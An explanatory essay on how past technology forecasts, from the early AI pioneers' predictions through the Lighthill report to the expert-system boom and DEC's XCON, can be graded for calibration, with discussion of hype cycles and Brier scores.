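# What Past Technology Forecasts Teach About Judging Claims About AGI

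## What is a technology expectation cycle, and what does it mean for a claim to be well calibrated?

A technology expectation cycle is a rise and fall in public expectations of a technology, along with the money and attention that follow them. Artificial intelligence (AI) has gone through several since the mid-1950s, when researchers named the field. Expert systems, programs that perform a narrow task using hand-written rules taken from interviews with specialists, rose and fell within about a decade. Nanotechnology drew large promises and firm dismissals, and so did the "singularity", a predicted point at which machines improve themselves or progress becomes too fast for people to follow. Enough time has passed to check many of these statements, and the record is relevant to the current dispute over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most or all of the intellectual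 work people can do. Definitions of AGI differ, so understanding a claim about it requires knowing which definition its author had in mind.

An idea's popularity is separate from its accuracy. Sociologists have studied how expectations of a technology gain and lose support, while meteorologists and statisticians have developed ways to score forecasts once the outcome is known. Judging old claims about technology requires some of both kinds of research.

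### How promises affect the outcome they describe

Sociologists of expectations treat statements about the future as actions that have effects in the present. In *Promising technology*, an early dissertation on the subject, Van Lente (1993) studied expectations at three scales: a research project inside the chemical company AKZO, the growth of membrane technology as a field, and the worldwide race to build high-definition television. Van Lente's central claim is that promises turn into requirements. At AKZO, expectations set the research agenda and protected the project.

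Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, describe the steps of an expectation cycle. Someone offers a rather vague picture of a possible world. Supporters derive from it particular functions that the technology would have to perform, and these define a protected space with a budget and a list of tasks. Researchers in that space must then deliver what began as a hope. Their results lead to a revised promise, and the cycle repeats. Over several cycles the gap between the promise and laboratory results may narrow, though Borup and Konrad add that it does not always.

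A promise therefore has to attract supporters. In *Artificial intelligence*, a study of AI in Germany, Hirsch-Kreinsen (2023) writes that the promise must be general enough to interest outsiders, yet close enough to current research that they do not dismiss it as unrealistic. German AI researchers first put such a promise together at a meeting in Bonn in February 1975. Their aims were scientific, but the research ministry soon took notice.

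Recruiting also gives speakers a reason to overstate. For *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, Galanos (2023) interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain, mostly between 2017 and 2019. They worried that hype would harm their research by raising hopes they could not meet, but many admitted that they often had to exaggerate slightly to win funds. A public promise may therefore differ from what the speaker would privately bet on, although interviews like these cannot measure the size of the exaggeration. Critics can have a stake too, for instance when their own programme competes for the same budget.

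Unlike a weather forecast, a technology forecast may change what it describes. A promise can attract the money that makes it come true, and an influential dismissal can help confirm itself by driving money away. Promises can also hinder their own fulfillment. *Dual dynamics of promises and waiting games*, a study of nanotechnology in electronics and drug delivery, found that broad, open-ended promises carried great force in policy debates while companies held back from concrete investment, because nobody had said what customers would eventually want. A grader can still record whether a forecast came true, but that alone doesn't show that the forecaster had insight into the technology, since the forecast may have influenced the result.

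*The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) described expectations as, among other things, "wishful enactments of a desired future", a phrase that Shi and Herniman (2023) quote in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*. Scholars in this tradition tend to notice disappointments. The Expectations Network's *About the network* page states that early hype often turns out vastly out of proportion to eventual results, and gives stem cells and nanotechnology as examples of fields that rely on visionary claims. A collection of such conspicuous cases suffers from selection bias, meaning that the claims collected are not typical of the claims made, so it cannot be used to estimate what share of technological promises fail.

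### Gartner's hype cycle and its critics

The best-known picture of an expectation cycle is the "hype cycle," a curve that the consultancy Gartner introduced in 1995. Expectations climb steeply, drop, then rise gently and level off. Gartner sells yearly charts that place technologies along the curve.

Gartner divides the expectation cycle into five phases. In the Innovation Trigger, a possible breakthrough and early demonstrations bring publicity, often before any usable product exists. At the Peak of Inflated Expectations, the press reports some successes, often alongside scores of failures, and a few companies act. In the Trough of Disillusionment, interest wanes as trials fail to deliver. Some producers go out of business, and investment continues only if the survivors improve their products enough to satisfy early adopters. On the Slope of Enlightenment, businesses learn what the technology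 is good for, suppliers release second- and third-generation products, and more firms pay for pilots. On the Plateau of Productivity, mainstream adoption takes off.

In *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025) explain the cycle's shape as the sum of a bell-shaped curve of excitement and an S-shaped curve of technical maturity, which rises slowly, then fast, then levels off. Shi and Herniman pair the hype curve with a different S-curve, which Everett Rogers used in 1962 to show the share of people who have adopted an innovation, and they place most of the hype before adoption begins. Maturity and adoption are different quantities, since a machine can work well for years before many people buy it.

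Gartner's own wording is also unclear about what the curve measures. It defines the start by media interest, the middle by investment and business failures, and the end by adoption, so the vertical axis changes meaning along the way. Shi and Herniman note that users of the model waver between "expectation" and "visibility" as its measure. The phase descriptions also contain no numbers, so two analysts could put the same technology at different points without contradicting them.

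Researchers who compared the model with data criticized it. Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, traced the 46 technologies in Gartner's reports on energy and utilities from 2003 to 2009. They then checked three of these (tidal power, solar photovoltaics, and a type of power plant that turns fuel into gas before burning it) against counts of news articles and search requests. They wrote that they "must strongly criticize the existing approach" and urged Gartner to base it on a mathematical model. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for hype cycles in Gartner's technology databases and found that the reports were not consistent with one another as the model requires. They suggested that scholars keep the idea of a peak followed by disappointment and recovery, but not necessarily the curve.

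Some evidence supports that notion. Shi and Herniman cite a study by Alkemade and Suurs of several thousand public statements about biofuels in the Netherlands between 2000 and 2008, which found signs of hype around all three fuels it examined. But a technology need not have just one peak and one recovery. Borup and Konrad observe that expectations can collapse repeatedly in the same field, and Pitkäranta and Hyvönen point out that neural networks, programs that learn from examples through layers of simple connected units, went through several rounds of hype before their breakthrough in the 2010s. Other technologies never recover. A chart that ends in mainstream adoption fits the technologies that survive, but an observer during a slump cannot tell from the curve whether a recovery is coming.

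### Attention, funding, capability and use

Much of the confusion clears once one asks what is rising or falling. At least four things can, and they need not move together.

| What rises or falls | How to measure it | An example of a claim about it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | News articles, search requests | Press coverage of AI will halve within two years |
| Funding | Grants, private investment, research budgets | The government will end its AI programme by a given year |
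| Technical capability | Performance on a stated task | A program will beat the world chess champion by a given year |
| Use in the economy | Number of users, share of firms, effect on costs or output | A third of hospitals will use a diagnostic program by a given year |

An "AI winter" is a period of reduced funding and interest in AI after disappointed expectations. The term covers the top two rows of the table but doesn't describe the state of the technology. In the 1980s, Hirsch-Kreinsen recounts, AI in Germany attracted plenty of attention and money, but firms adopted expert systems very slowly. By the end of the decade, companies were cutting their AI research sharply, and the private funding that kept many institutes going had shrunk. Yet researchers continued through the 1990s, working on statistical methods of machine learning and reviving neural networks, the approach behind the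 boom of the 2010s. One of them wrote in 1994 that the boom years of the 1980s had left Germany with an AI research structure unequalled in Europe. That is an insider's judgement, but it is hard to reconcile with a general collapse.

Pitkäranta and Hyvönen make a similar point with numbers. They put 16 published illustrations of AI's ups and downs on a common scale from −10 (coldest) to +10 (hottest). The combined scores show a winter from 1995 to 2010. But between 2000 and 2010 there was a boom in research on the Semantic Web, a plan to give web pages a structure that reasoning programs could interpret. However, a scale built from illustrations reflects how later writers remember a period, which may differ from what happened to budgets. The standard classification of computing research also puts the Semantic Web under information systems, so whether this winter contained an AI boom depends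 partly on what counts as AI.

Galanos objects to the winter metaphor on related grounds, arguing that AI is a collection of applications that kept developing through the supposed winters, and that the word suggests another winter must come. Galanos also argues that hype tends to move between social groups more than it fades. When grading forecasts, then, a fall in funding does not refute a claim about capability. Similarly, a forecast that half of all firms would use a machine is not correct just because the machine is capable.

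### Claims and resolution criteria

For grading purposes, a claim is a public statement about the future with a named source and a known date. Resolution criteria are the written conditions for judging whether it came true. Many famous predictions about technology have a source and a date but no resolution criteria.

Pitkäranta and Hyvönen give the example of Hyacinth Nwana, a researcher who wrote in 1996 that software agents, programs that act for a user with some independence, were "here to stay", and that an information-based organisation that did not invest in them might be committing "commercial hara-kiri". Three years later Nwana and a co-author wrote that such assumptions had been too high. In 2026 companies do use AI agents, built on language models that did not exist in 1996. One grader might call the original statement a timing error, a claim that comes true earlier or later than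 stated. Another might see definition drift, a change in what a term means between the making of a claim and its grading, and refuse to count today's agents. Nobody can settle the matter, because Nwana named no deadline and no level of use. If he had written that half of the 500 largest American companies would have agents handling customer orders by the end of 2001, readers in 2002 could have checked.

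It helps to write the criteria down at the start because people's memory of them is unreliable. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, a study centred on transplanting animal organs into people, Brown and Michael (2003) note that people often redefine earlier expectations to fit what happened. They also describe how people use memories of failed futures to argue about new ones. Both habits are familiar in AI. Hirsch-Kreinsen quotes a German AI scientist who complained in 1994 of an "old game" in which researchers promise a result in ten years and, ten years later, promise it in twenty. The complaint may well be fair, but it is a recollection, and checking it would take a list of who promised what and when. Distant deadlines make checking even harder, which is one reason Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, regards AGI hype as a special kind.

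### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasts that state probabilities are well calibrated when those probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance should happen. A single event that fails to happen doesn't prove its forecast wrong, because about 30% of such events should fail to happen. Calibration therefore has to be judged over a whole set of forecasts.

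A fair test of calibration takes more forecasts than most commentators make. If someone correctly assigns a 90% probability to each of ten unrelated events, there is still about a 7% chance that seven or fewer will happen. If the ten events all depend on a common cause, such as whether one large AI project succeeds, the ten forecasts provide little more information than one.

The usual measure of accuracy for such forecasts is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. For each claim, take the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Square the difference, then average over all *N* claims:

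Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ(*p* − *o*)²

A lower Brier score is better, and a perfect score is 0. A 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Squaring penalizes confident errors heavily, so someone who always says 90% must be right more than 70% of the time to beat someone who always says 50%.

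The score also rewards honesty. If the true chance of an event is *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so reporting a number above or below *q* worsens the expected score. Galanos's interviews suggest that a researcher pitching to a funder has different incentives, and a bolder number may help win the funding.

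A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. Suppose 60 of 200 claims come true. Anna knows only that about 30% of such claims succeed, so she gives each one a 30% chance. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help distinguish the 60 claims that come true from the other 140. Ben gives 50 of the claims a 90% chance, and 45 of them come true. He gives the remaining 150 a 10% chance, and 15 of them come true. He is also perfectly calibrated, but his Brier score is 0.09 and Anna's is 0.21 (lower is better).

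The difference of 0.12 measures how well Ben sorted the likely claims from the unlikely ones. Statisticians call this quality "resolution", a term unrelated to resolution criteria. Anna's rule is still useful as a baseline forecast, a simple rule that a forecaster must beat to show skill. A score of 0.20 is modestly better than the score from always forecasting 50%, but barely better than Anna's 0.21, which requires only knowing how often such claims come true.

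## What did the first AI researchers and their critics predict, and who was right?

Almost none of the AI forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s stated a probability, so most can't be given Brier scores. We can still check whether each one had a deadline and whether the event happened in time, and we should check the critics' claims too. The critics were mostly right in their objections to particular methods, but wrong to claim that no computer could ever do the job.

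### The founders' forecasts

AI got its name from a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. The organizers, among them John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and Claude Shannon, thought ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on at least one of several problems, such as getting machines to use language or form concepts. This was far too optimistic, but *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) considers the plan sensible for its time. The organizers had a record of turning hard problems into simple models and then into working machines, and nobody yet knew that understanding English would be much harder for a computer than advanced calculation.

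Forecasts with dates soon followed. On November 14, 1957, Herbert Simon spoke at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. The talk, joint work with Allen Newell, was published as Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). The Conversable Economist blog post *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints its four ten-year forecasts.

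| Forecast for November 1967 | Result at the deadline | Later history |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | Wrong | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | Wrong | Came true decades late |
| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | Too vague to grade | Depends on which critics count, and how many |
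| Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them | Wrong | Some psychologists borrowed ideas and vocabulary from AI |

The chess forecast came true, but in forty years instead of ten. Some early researchers also believed that a program that could master chess would contain the core of human intelligence. That belief was a separate error, since Deep Blue could do little except play chess.

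The music forecast is harder to grade because Simon and Newell didn't specify which critics had to accept the music or how many had to agree. In the same talk, Simon mentioned that a computer at the University of Illinois was already composing music, and said a competent judge had found the results aesthetically interesting. A lenient grader could therefore call the forecast nearly true when he made it.

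Simon had some evidence for his confidence. One program had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, another played a fair game of checkers, and he and Newell had helped write one that proved theorems in logic. He conceded that such examples were "still very few". Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* includes a recollection by someone who knew more about chess, had seen the articles on the chess program behind the forecast, and laughed. The recollection dates the talk to 1956, a year too early.

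In 1960 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016), a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, quotes the surrounding passage. There Simon appealed to comparative advantage, the economic principle that work goes to whoever has the greatest relative edge in it. If a machine types ten times as fast as a person and digs twice as fast, it is better at both, but it makes sense for the machine to type and the person to dig. On this basis, Simon expected people to keep jobs involving rough physical surroundings, face-to-face service or some kinds of unprogrammed problem solving.

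Muehlhauser concludes that Simon may not have meant human-level AI. But Simon distinguished what machines could do "technologically" from what people would do "economically", and comparative advantage applies even when machines can do everything. The added context therefore doesn't change the claim about capability, which was wrong in 1980. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh quotes another, less ambiguous forecast that Simon made in 1960. Simon wrote that in "much less than 25 years" it would be technically possible to substitute machines for "any and all human functions in organizations".

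In his economic forecast, Simon expected the mix of jobs to change by 1980, without mass idleness. He thought a larger share of the workforce would be "mahouts and wheelbarrow pushers" (a mahout drives elephants) and a smaller share would be scientists and executives. In the United States, the share of professionals and managers grew instead.

Minsky wrote in 1961 that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". The word "may" makes this almost impossible to refute, though no such machine existed when Minsky died in 2016. In 1967 he wrote more firmly that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, this forecast failed, because programs still could not hold an ordinary conversation between 1992 and 1997. Others went further, including the mathematician I. J. Good, who guessed in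 1962 that machines able to design better machines would arrive in 1978.

Simon, Newell and Minsky mostly worked on programs that manipulate symbols according to explicit rules. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt took a different approach with the Perceptron, an early neural network that learned to sort images into two categories. According to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*, the Mark I version filled a room and had 400 light sensors. In its simplest form, a perceptron multiplies each input *x* by a weight *w*, adds up the results, and answers "yes" if the total is above a threshold *t*:

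*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … > *t*

After a wrong answer it adjusts the weights, which makes the right answer more likely next time.

In July 1958 the New York Times, citing the U.S. Navy, reported that the Perceptron would lead to machines able to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence", as The Conversation recounts. This forecast had no deadline, and there is still no agreed test for its claim about consciousness. It also reached the public through a reporter, so the claims Rosenblatt published under his own name are safer to judge. That summer Rosenblatt (1958) announced that the world was "now about to witness the birth" of a machine that could identify its surroundings "without any human training or control". No such machine was about to appear, so the claim was wrong. But much larger neural networks now recognize images, talk and write, so Rosenblatt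 was more right about the approach than about the device.

### The "three to eight years" quotation

Minsky may never have made the boldest forecast attributed to him. In a November 1970 Life article about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". The machine would be a genius within months of starting to educate itself. Darrach added that other researchers thought 15 years more realistic.

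Muehlhauser collected the objections to Darrach's article. Two histories of AI report that Minsky denied the quotation when it appeared and wrote a rebuttal. In a 1997 book, Minsky called it "made up". Bert Raphael, who spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said the robot, Shakey, was out of action during the visit because his group was switching computers. Darrach nevertheless described Shakey hurrying from office to office. He also misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and wrote that Shakey could explore the Moon for months without instructions from Earth. The historian Daniel Crevier says Shakey could barely get down a straight corridor.

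Minsky had a motive to disown a failed forecast, and Muehlhauser did not find a copy of his rebuttal. Minsky later said he had agreed with McCarthy's estimate of four to 400 years, a range that almost no outcome could contradict. The earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky citing that estimate is from 1981, so it is weak evidence of what Minsky thought in 1970.

Even so, Darrach's other errors make the article an unreliable source for the quotation. An archive of forecasts should mark it as disputed and judge Minsky by the 1967 sentence, which he published himself. Many later writers have not noted the dispute. The Conversation, for example, presented the Life wording as Minsky's claim without mentioning his denial.

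### What other researchers expected

A list of famous forecasts suffers from selection bias, since most early AI papers gave no dates at all. The earliest known survey gives a broader picture. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Of these, 27% expected a computer with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected one in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought it would take longer. (The figures add up to 101% because of rounding.)

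The most optimistic group's deadline passed in 1992 without such a machine. The middle group had until 2022, and by most definitions it was wrong too. The 42% who chose the longest period gave the best answer. Nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were, so we can't measure their calibration.

The poll has other weaknesses. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that little is known about the poll's methods, including whether Michie ran it. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* counts 63 responses instead of 67, and points out that there seem to have been only five possible answers, so someone who expected human-level AI in 35 years may have had to choose 50. By 1972 researchers had also lived through several disappointments, so the poll cannot show what they believed in 1960. The mood was cautious in 1973, when Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, in *Forecasting and assessing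 the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, described machines as "still remote" from intelligence comparable to human thought.

Muehlhauser did find some earlier forecasts that were cautious. In 1961 Shannon, the founder of information theory, said that pattern recognition and translation might require a new type of computer, in which groups of components performed a function together. In 1963 he expected remarkable advances from heuristic programming (programming with rules of thumb) over the next ten or twenty years, but nothing spectacular from simulated neurons in that time without a breakthrough in neurophysiology. He thought machines smarter than people were a long way off. These forecasts have proved more accurate than Simon's or Minsky's.

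In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider enthusiastically predicted something more modest, a partnership in which people would set the goals and computers would do the routine work. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own until 1980. He wrote that this left perhaps 15 years to enjoy the partnership, though it "may be 10 or 500". People later used computers roughly as he described.

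At a 1961 panel discussion, Minsky bet, without setting a deadline, that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could read handwriting faster than a person if someone programmed it properly. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs who said he was no expert on computers, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

### Critics of the method and critics of the whole idea

The librarian Mortimer Taube published one of the first book-length attacks on AI in 1961. He relied mainly on Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Taube thought this ruled out machine intelligence. Muehlhauser objects that if the theorem does not stop a brain from being intelligent, it is unclear why it should stop a machine. Armstrong and colleagues point out that a similar argument by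 the philosopher J. R. Lucas tacitly assumes that a working computer reasons with perfect logic, when it might make mistakes as a person does.

Taube also argued that translation needs intuition and that computers cannot have any, but he gave little reason for the second claim. He seemed to say that machine learning was impossible while admitting that programs had learned to play checkers. One of them, by Arthur Samuel, eventually played far better than Samuel did. Muehlhauser stopped reading the book after four chapters, so his low opinion covers only those. Taube was right that translation would be difficult, but his arguments gave readers little reason to think so.

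A government committee, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), made a stronger case about translation in 1966. It reported that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". Michie, an AI researcher, later agreed that the early projects had failed because they assumed a machine could translate a text without understanding its subject. He borrowed an example from Terry Winograd, who wrote a program that could discuss a simple world of blocks. In one version of the example, city councilmen refuse some women a permit to demonstrate because "they" fear violence. In the other, the councilmen refuse because "they" advocate revolution. Readers who know something about politics can tell that "they" means the councilmen in the first version and the women in the second. A translator into French also needs to know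 this, because French has masculine and feminine words for "they".

ALPAC was right. It made a claim about the near future, so the success of machine translation decades later does not contradict it.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote the most substantial critique of the period, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, which the research institute RAND published in 1965. He expanded it into the book *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972. Dreyfus observed that AI researchers tended to succeed on an easy version of a problem, make grand claims, and then run into unexpected trouble. He also argued that people use context and unconscious processes to recognize objects and interpret ambiguous sentences, and that computers worked very differently. These criticisms held up well. In the 1970s researchers found that their techniques worked on simplified problems but failed outside them.

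It is less clear whether Dreyfus also claimed that AI was impossible. Armstrong and colleagues point to passages in which he suggested that computers might be near the limit of their abilities, and that researchers would eventually have to consider "non-digital automata". Digital computers have since gone far past any limit that was near in 1965. Muehlhauser more generously argues that by "digital computer" Dreyfus often meant one programmed with the symbolic methods of the day. Dreyfus later said that he had never called AI's goals impossible, but Armstrong and colleagues ignore this because they grade people on what they originally wrote. On that basis, Dreyfus was right about the symbolic methods of the day but wrong, or at best careless, about what digital computers could do.

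Armstrong and colleagues think people in 1965 had good reasons to doubt Dreyfus, since he was an outsider contradicting the experts. Muehlhauser thinks Dreyfus's report would probably have persuaded him at the time, partly because AI researchers barely answered it and often misrepresented it when they did. He guesses that he might have shared Simon's optimism after fewer than 15 hours of study, but would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce after more than 40. He admits that hindsight makes this hard to judge.

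Minsky was a critic too, though of neural networks. He and Seymour Papert proved limits on simple perceptrons in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. To see how such a proof works, suppose a perceptron has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "yes" when exactly one of them is 1.

- When both inputs are 0, the total is 0. The answer should be "no", so *t* must be at least 0.
- When only one input is 1, the answer should be "yes", so *w*₁ > *t* and *w*₂ > *t*.
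- When both inputs are 1, the total is *w*₁ + *w*₂. This is more than 2*t*, which is at least *t*, so the perceptron answers "yes". It should answer "no".

No choice of weights solves the problem, so training cannot help. Adding a layer of units between the inputs and the output solves it. One unit can detect that at least one input is 1, another can detect that both are, and the output unit can produce a "yes" when only the first is active. Minsky and Papert suspected that extra layers would not be much use in general. They offered this as an intuition, not a theorem, and it was wrong, though their theorems still hold. According to a leading textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, funding for neural network research soon fell to almost nothing.

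### The Lighthill report

The most consequential critique in Britain came from James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge. The Science Research Council, which funded university research, asked him to review AI because its chairman doubted he could find a neutral panel of experts. Haigh writes that the council wanted to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, the most important in the country. Lighthill was new to the subject and spent two months on it. McCarthy noted in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* that Lighthill mentioned many authors but no specific papers. The council published the review with responses from Michie and other scientists in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

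Lighthill approved of industrial automation and of using computers to study the nervous system. He saw little future in the work that was supposed to connect the two fields, which included robots and general problem solving. His best argument was the "combinatorial explosion". A program with ten options at each step has ten billion possible sequences of ten steps. A general method that searches through them soon becomes too slow unless programmers give it detailed knowledge of the problem.

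Michie agreed that this was the great obstacle, but he thought knowledge could overcome it. One of his examples was whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two opposite corners are removed. Trying every arrangement would take far too long. But opposite corners have the same color, so removing them leaves unequal numbers of white and black squares. The dominoes can't cover the board because each one covers one square of each color.

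Michie also described DENDRAL, a program that identified chemical compounds. For one compound with 11,428,365 possible structures, DENDRAL used chemical knowledge and one kind of laboratory measurement to narrow the list to 22,366, then used a second kind of measurement to narrow it to one.

Lighthill also made a testable forecast. According to Wikipedia's *Lighthill report*, he expected that within 25 years automation would become ordinary engineering, the study of the nervous system would merge with psychology and neurobiology, and researchers would abandon the work between these two areas. In 1998 researchers were still working on robots, computer vision and general problem solving, so he was wrong about the last prediction, which was the one he cared about most.

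AI research had produced some results by 1973. SIGART (1973), the newsletter of the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), described an Edinburgh robot that could take a heap of toy parts, pick out the ones it needed and assemble a toy. This gives some support to both the researchers and their critics, since the robot worked but took about an hour and a half per toy.

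### Was there a "first AI winter"?

Popular histories often describe an AI winter from about 1974 to 1980 and trace it to Lighthill. Some funders did cut back. The American government had already stopped paying for machine translation after the ALPAC report. Britain's Science Research Council declined to renew its main grant to Michie's robotics team, which in mid-1973 was surviving on money from continental Europe. One history that Muehlhauser quotes says the British government ended support for AI at all but two universities.

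The largest American funder was the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA), which spent about $4.5 million on AI in 1973. The National Science Foundation spent another $1.5 million. Congress barred ARPA from funding research without a direct military purpose. Haigh dates this change to 1973 and attributes it to worries about military influence on universities during the Vietnam War. The agency then attached more conditions to its grants. It is unclear whether Lighthill's report affected American funders.

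Haigh argues that the field as a whole kept growing. Membership of SIGART, the artificial intelligence group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, when one in eleven ACM members belonged to it. The ACM grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977, and the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in English-language books.

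These figures are good evidence of interest in AI but weak evidence of funding. In 1973 an ACM member could join SIGART for $3 a year, and many who joined were probably not AI researchers. Neither Haigh nor Muehlhauser provides a full record of AI budgets. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson recalled that the promise of useful applications kept overall funding up during the 1970s, and he described 1975 to 1985 as "boomtimes". The evidence points to severe cuts in some places and growing interest almost everywhere else. Haigh suggests that the elite laboratories felt any DARPA cuts most, and that people from those laboratories were the most likely to write memoirs, which may explain the decade's bleak reputation.

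Confident dates for human-level AI became rare. In the memorandum *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence* (1973), McCarthy still expected machines to perform any intellectual task that people can, but he said only that this would "ultimately" be possible. A later search for published forecasts of human-level AI found only three that individuals made between 1971 and 1992. Many researchers had turned from general problem solving to programs like DENDRAL, which used detailed knowledge of one narrow subject.

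## Why did expert systems boom and then fail?

Expert systems did useful work at some large companies in the 1980s. But most buyers couldn't keep them up to date, and the industry that sold them soon collapsed. Its promises had been narrower than Simon's and Minsky's in the 1960s. Muehlhauser found that excitement in the early 1980s was mostly about profitable programs for specialized tasks, and much less about human-level AI. The larger promises accompanied government funding.

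### From interview to rules

An ordinary payroll program has the tax rules built into the code that calculates pay. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) points out that programmers would have to recode those rules before the program could give tax advice. An expert system stores its knowledge separately from the code that uses it, usually as a list of if-then rules. That code, called the inference engine, applies the rules to each case.

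The approach's main promoter was Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford University, who had helped develop DENDRAL. His group later built Mycin, which diagnosed blood infections. The group then extracted Mycin's inference engine to make Emycin, a "shell" that could take rules from any other field.

Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how people filled an expert system shell with rules. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed specialists, wrote rules based on their answers, and tested them on sample cases. When the system made a mistake, the engineer traced the chain of rules behind it and asked the specialist what to change. Feigenbaum argued that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match the decisions of a skilled professional.

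Here is a simplified example for a program that checks computer orders. A controller is a circuit board that connects a disk drive to the rest of the computer.

1. If a disk drive has no controller, add a controller to the order.
2. If a controller has no slot and a cabinet has a free slot, put the controller in that slot.
3. If a controller has no slot and no cabinet has a free slot, add a cabinet to the order.

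Suppose a customer orders a disk drive but no controller, and the only cabinet is full. At first only rule 1 applies, so the engine adds a controller. Now rule 3 applies, so the engine adds a cabinet. That makes rule 2 apply, and the engine puts the controller in the new cabinet. No more rules apply, so the engine stops. Nobody had to write this sequence in advance.

A specialist might then object that a drive shared by two computers needs two controllers. The engineer can add a fourth rule for shared drives without changing the first three. Rules 1 and 4 will both apply to a shared drive, so the engine has to choose between them. One common method is to pick the rule that uses more of the facts, on the assumption that someone wrote it for the special case.

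### XCON at Digital Equipment

The most famous commercial expert system checked orders for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), which let customers choose the parts of their computers individually. A typical VAX-11/780 had about 90 components, and about a fifth of orders lacked something the machine needed. DEC had tried to automate the checking with conventional programs and failed.

John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University took on the problem in December 1978. He called his program R1, and DEC called it XCON. In *The Formative Years* (1981), McDermott recalled that the first version had about 250 rules and took about three months of one person's work. He guessed that it had half the knowledge it needed. By September 1979 it had about 750 rules, because the special cases took twice as much knowledge as the basic task. In *R1* (1980), McDermott counted 772 rules, 480 of them for configuring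 computers. The other 292 held more general knowledge that the program needed to use those 480. Histories often give only the figure of 480.

Late in 1979 DEC gave XCON 50 real orders, and six experts spent an hour or more checking each result. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and DEC expected the program to configure at least 90% of orders correctly soon. But between May and December 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. Some were false alarms or came from errors in the order data, but about three-fifths involved faults in XCON's rules or part descriptions. That suggests XCON got roughly a quarter of orders wrong. McDermott concluded that the program had still processed only a tiny fraction of the orders customers could place, so the 50-order test had been a poor guide.

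XCON did improve. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* reports that by 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, while Middlesex University gives an estimate of $25 million for XCON alone.

In 1981 McDermott reported that his team had added two unplanned features to XCON with almost no change to its existing rules, which then numbered about 850. He took this as support for the common claim that rule-based programs are easy to extend. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that by 1987 XCON had 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year, and was becoming steadily harder to modify. DEC developed a new programming language largely to make the upkeep manageable. The claim had held for XCON only while the system was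 small. XCON also ended up with far more than Feigenbaum's few hundred rules, though partly because DEC kept adding new computers for it to configure.

Stephen Polit of DEC wrote in *R1 And Beyond* (1984) that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. DEC's engineers needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could maintain XCON themselves. The company then set up a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Haigh writes that 59 technical staff were maintaining DEC's internal expert systems by 1989.

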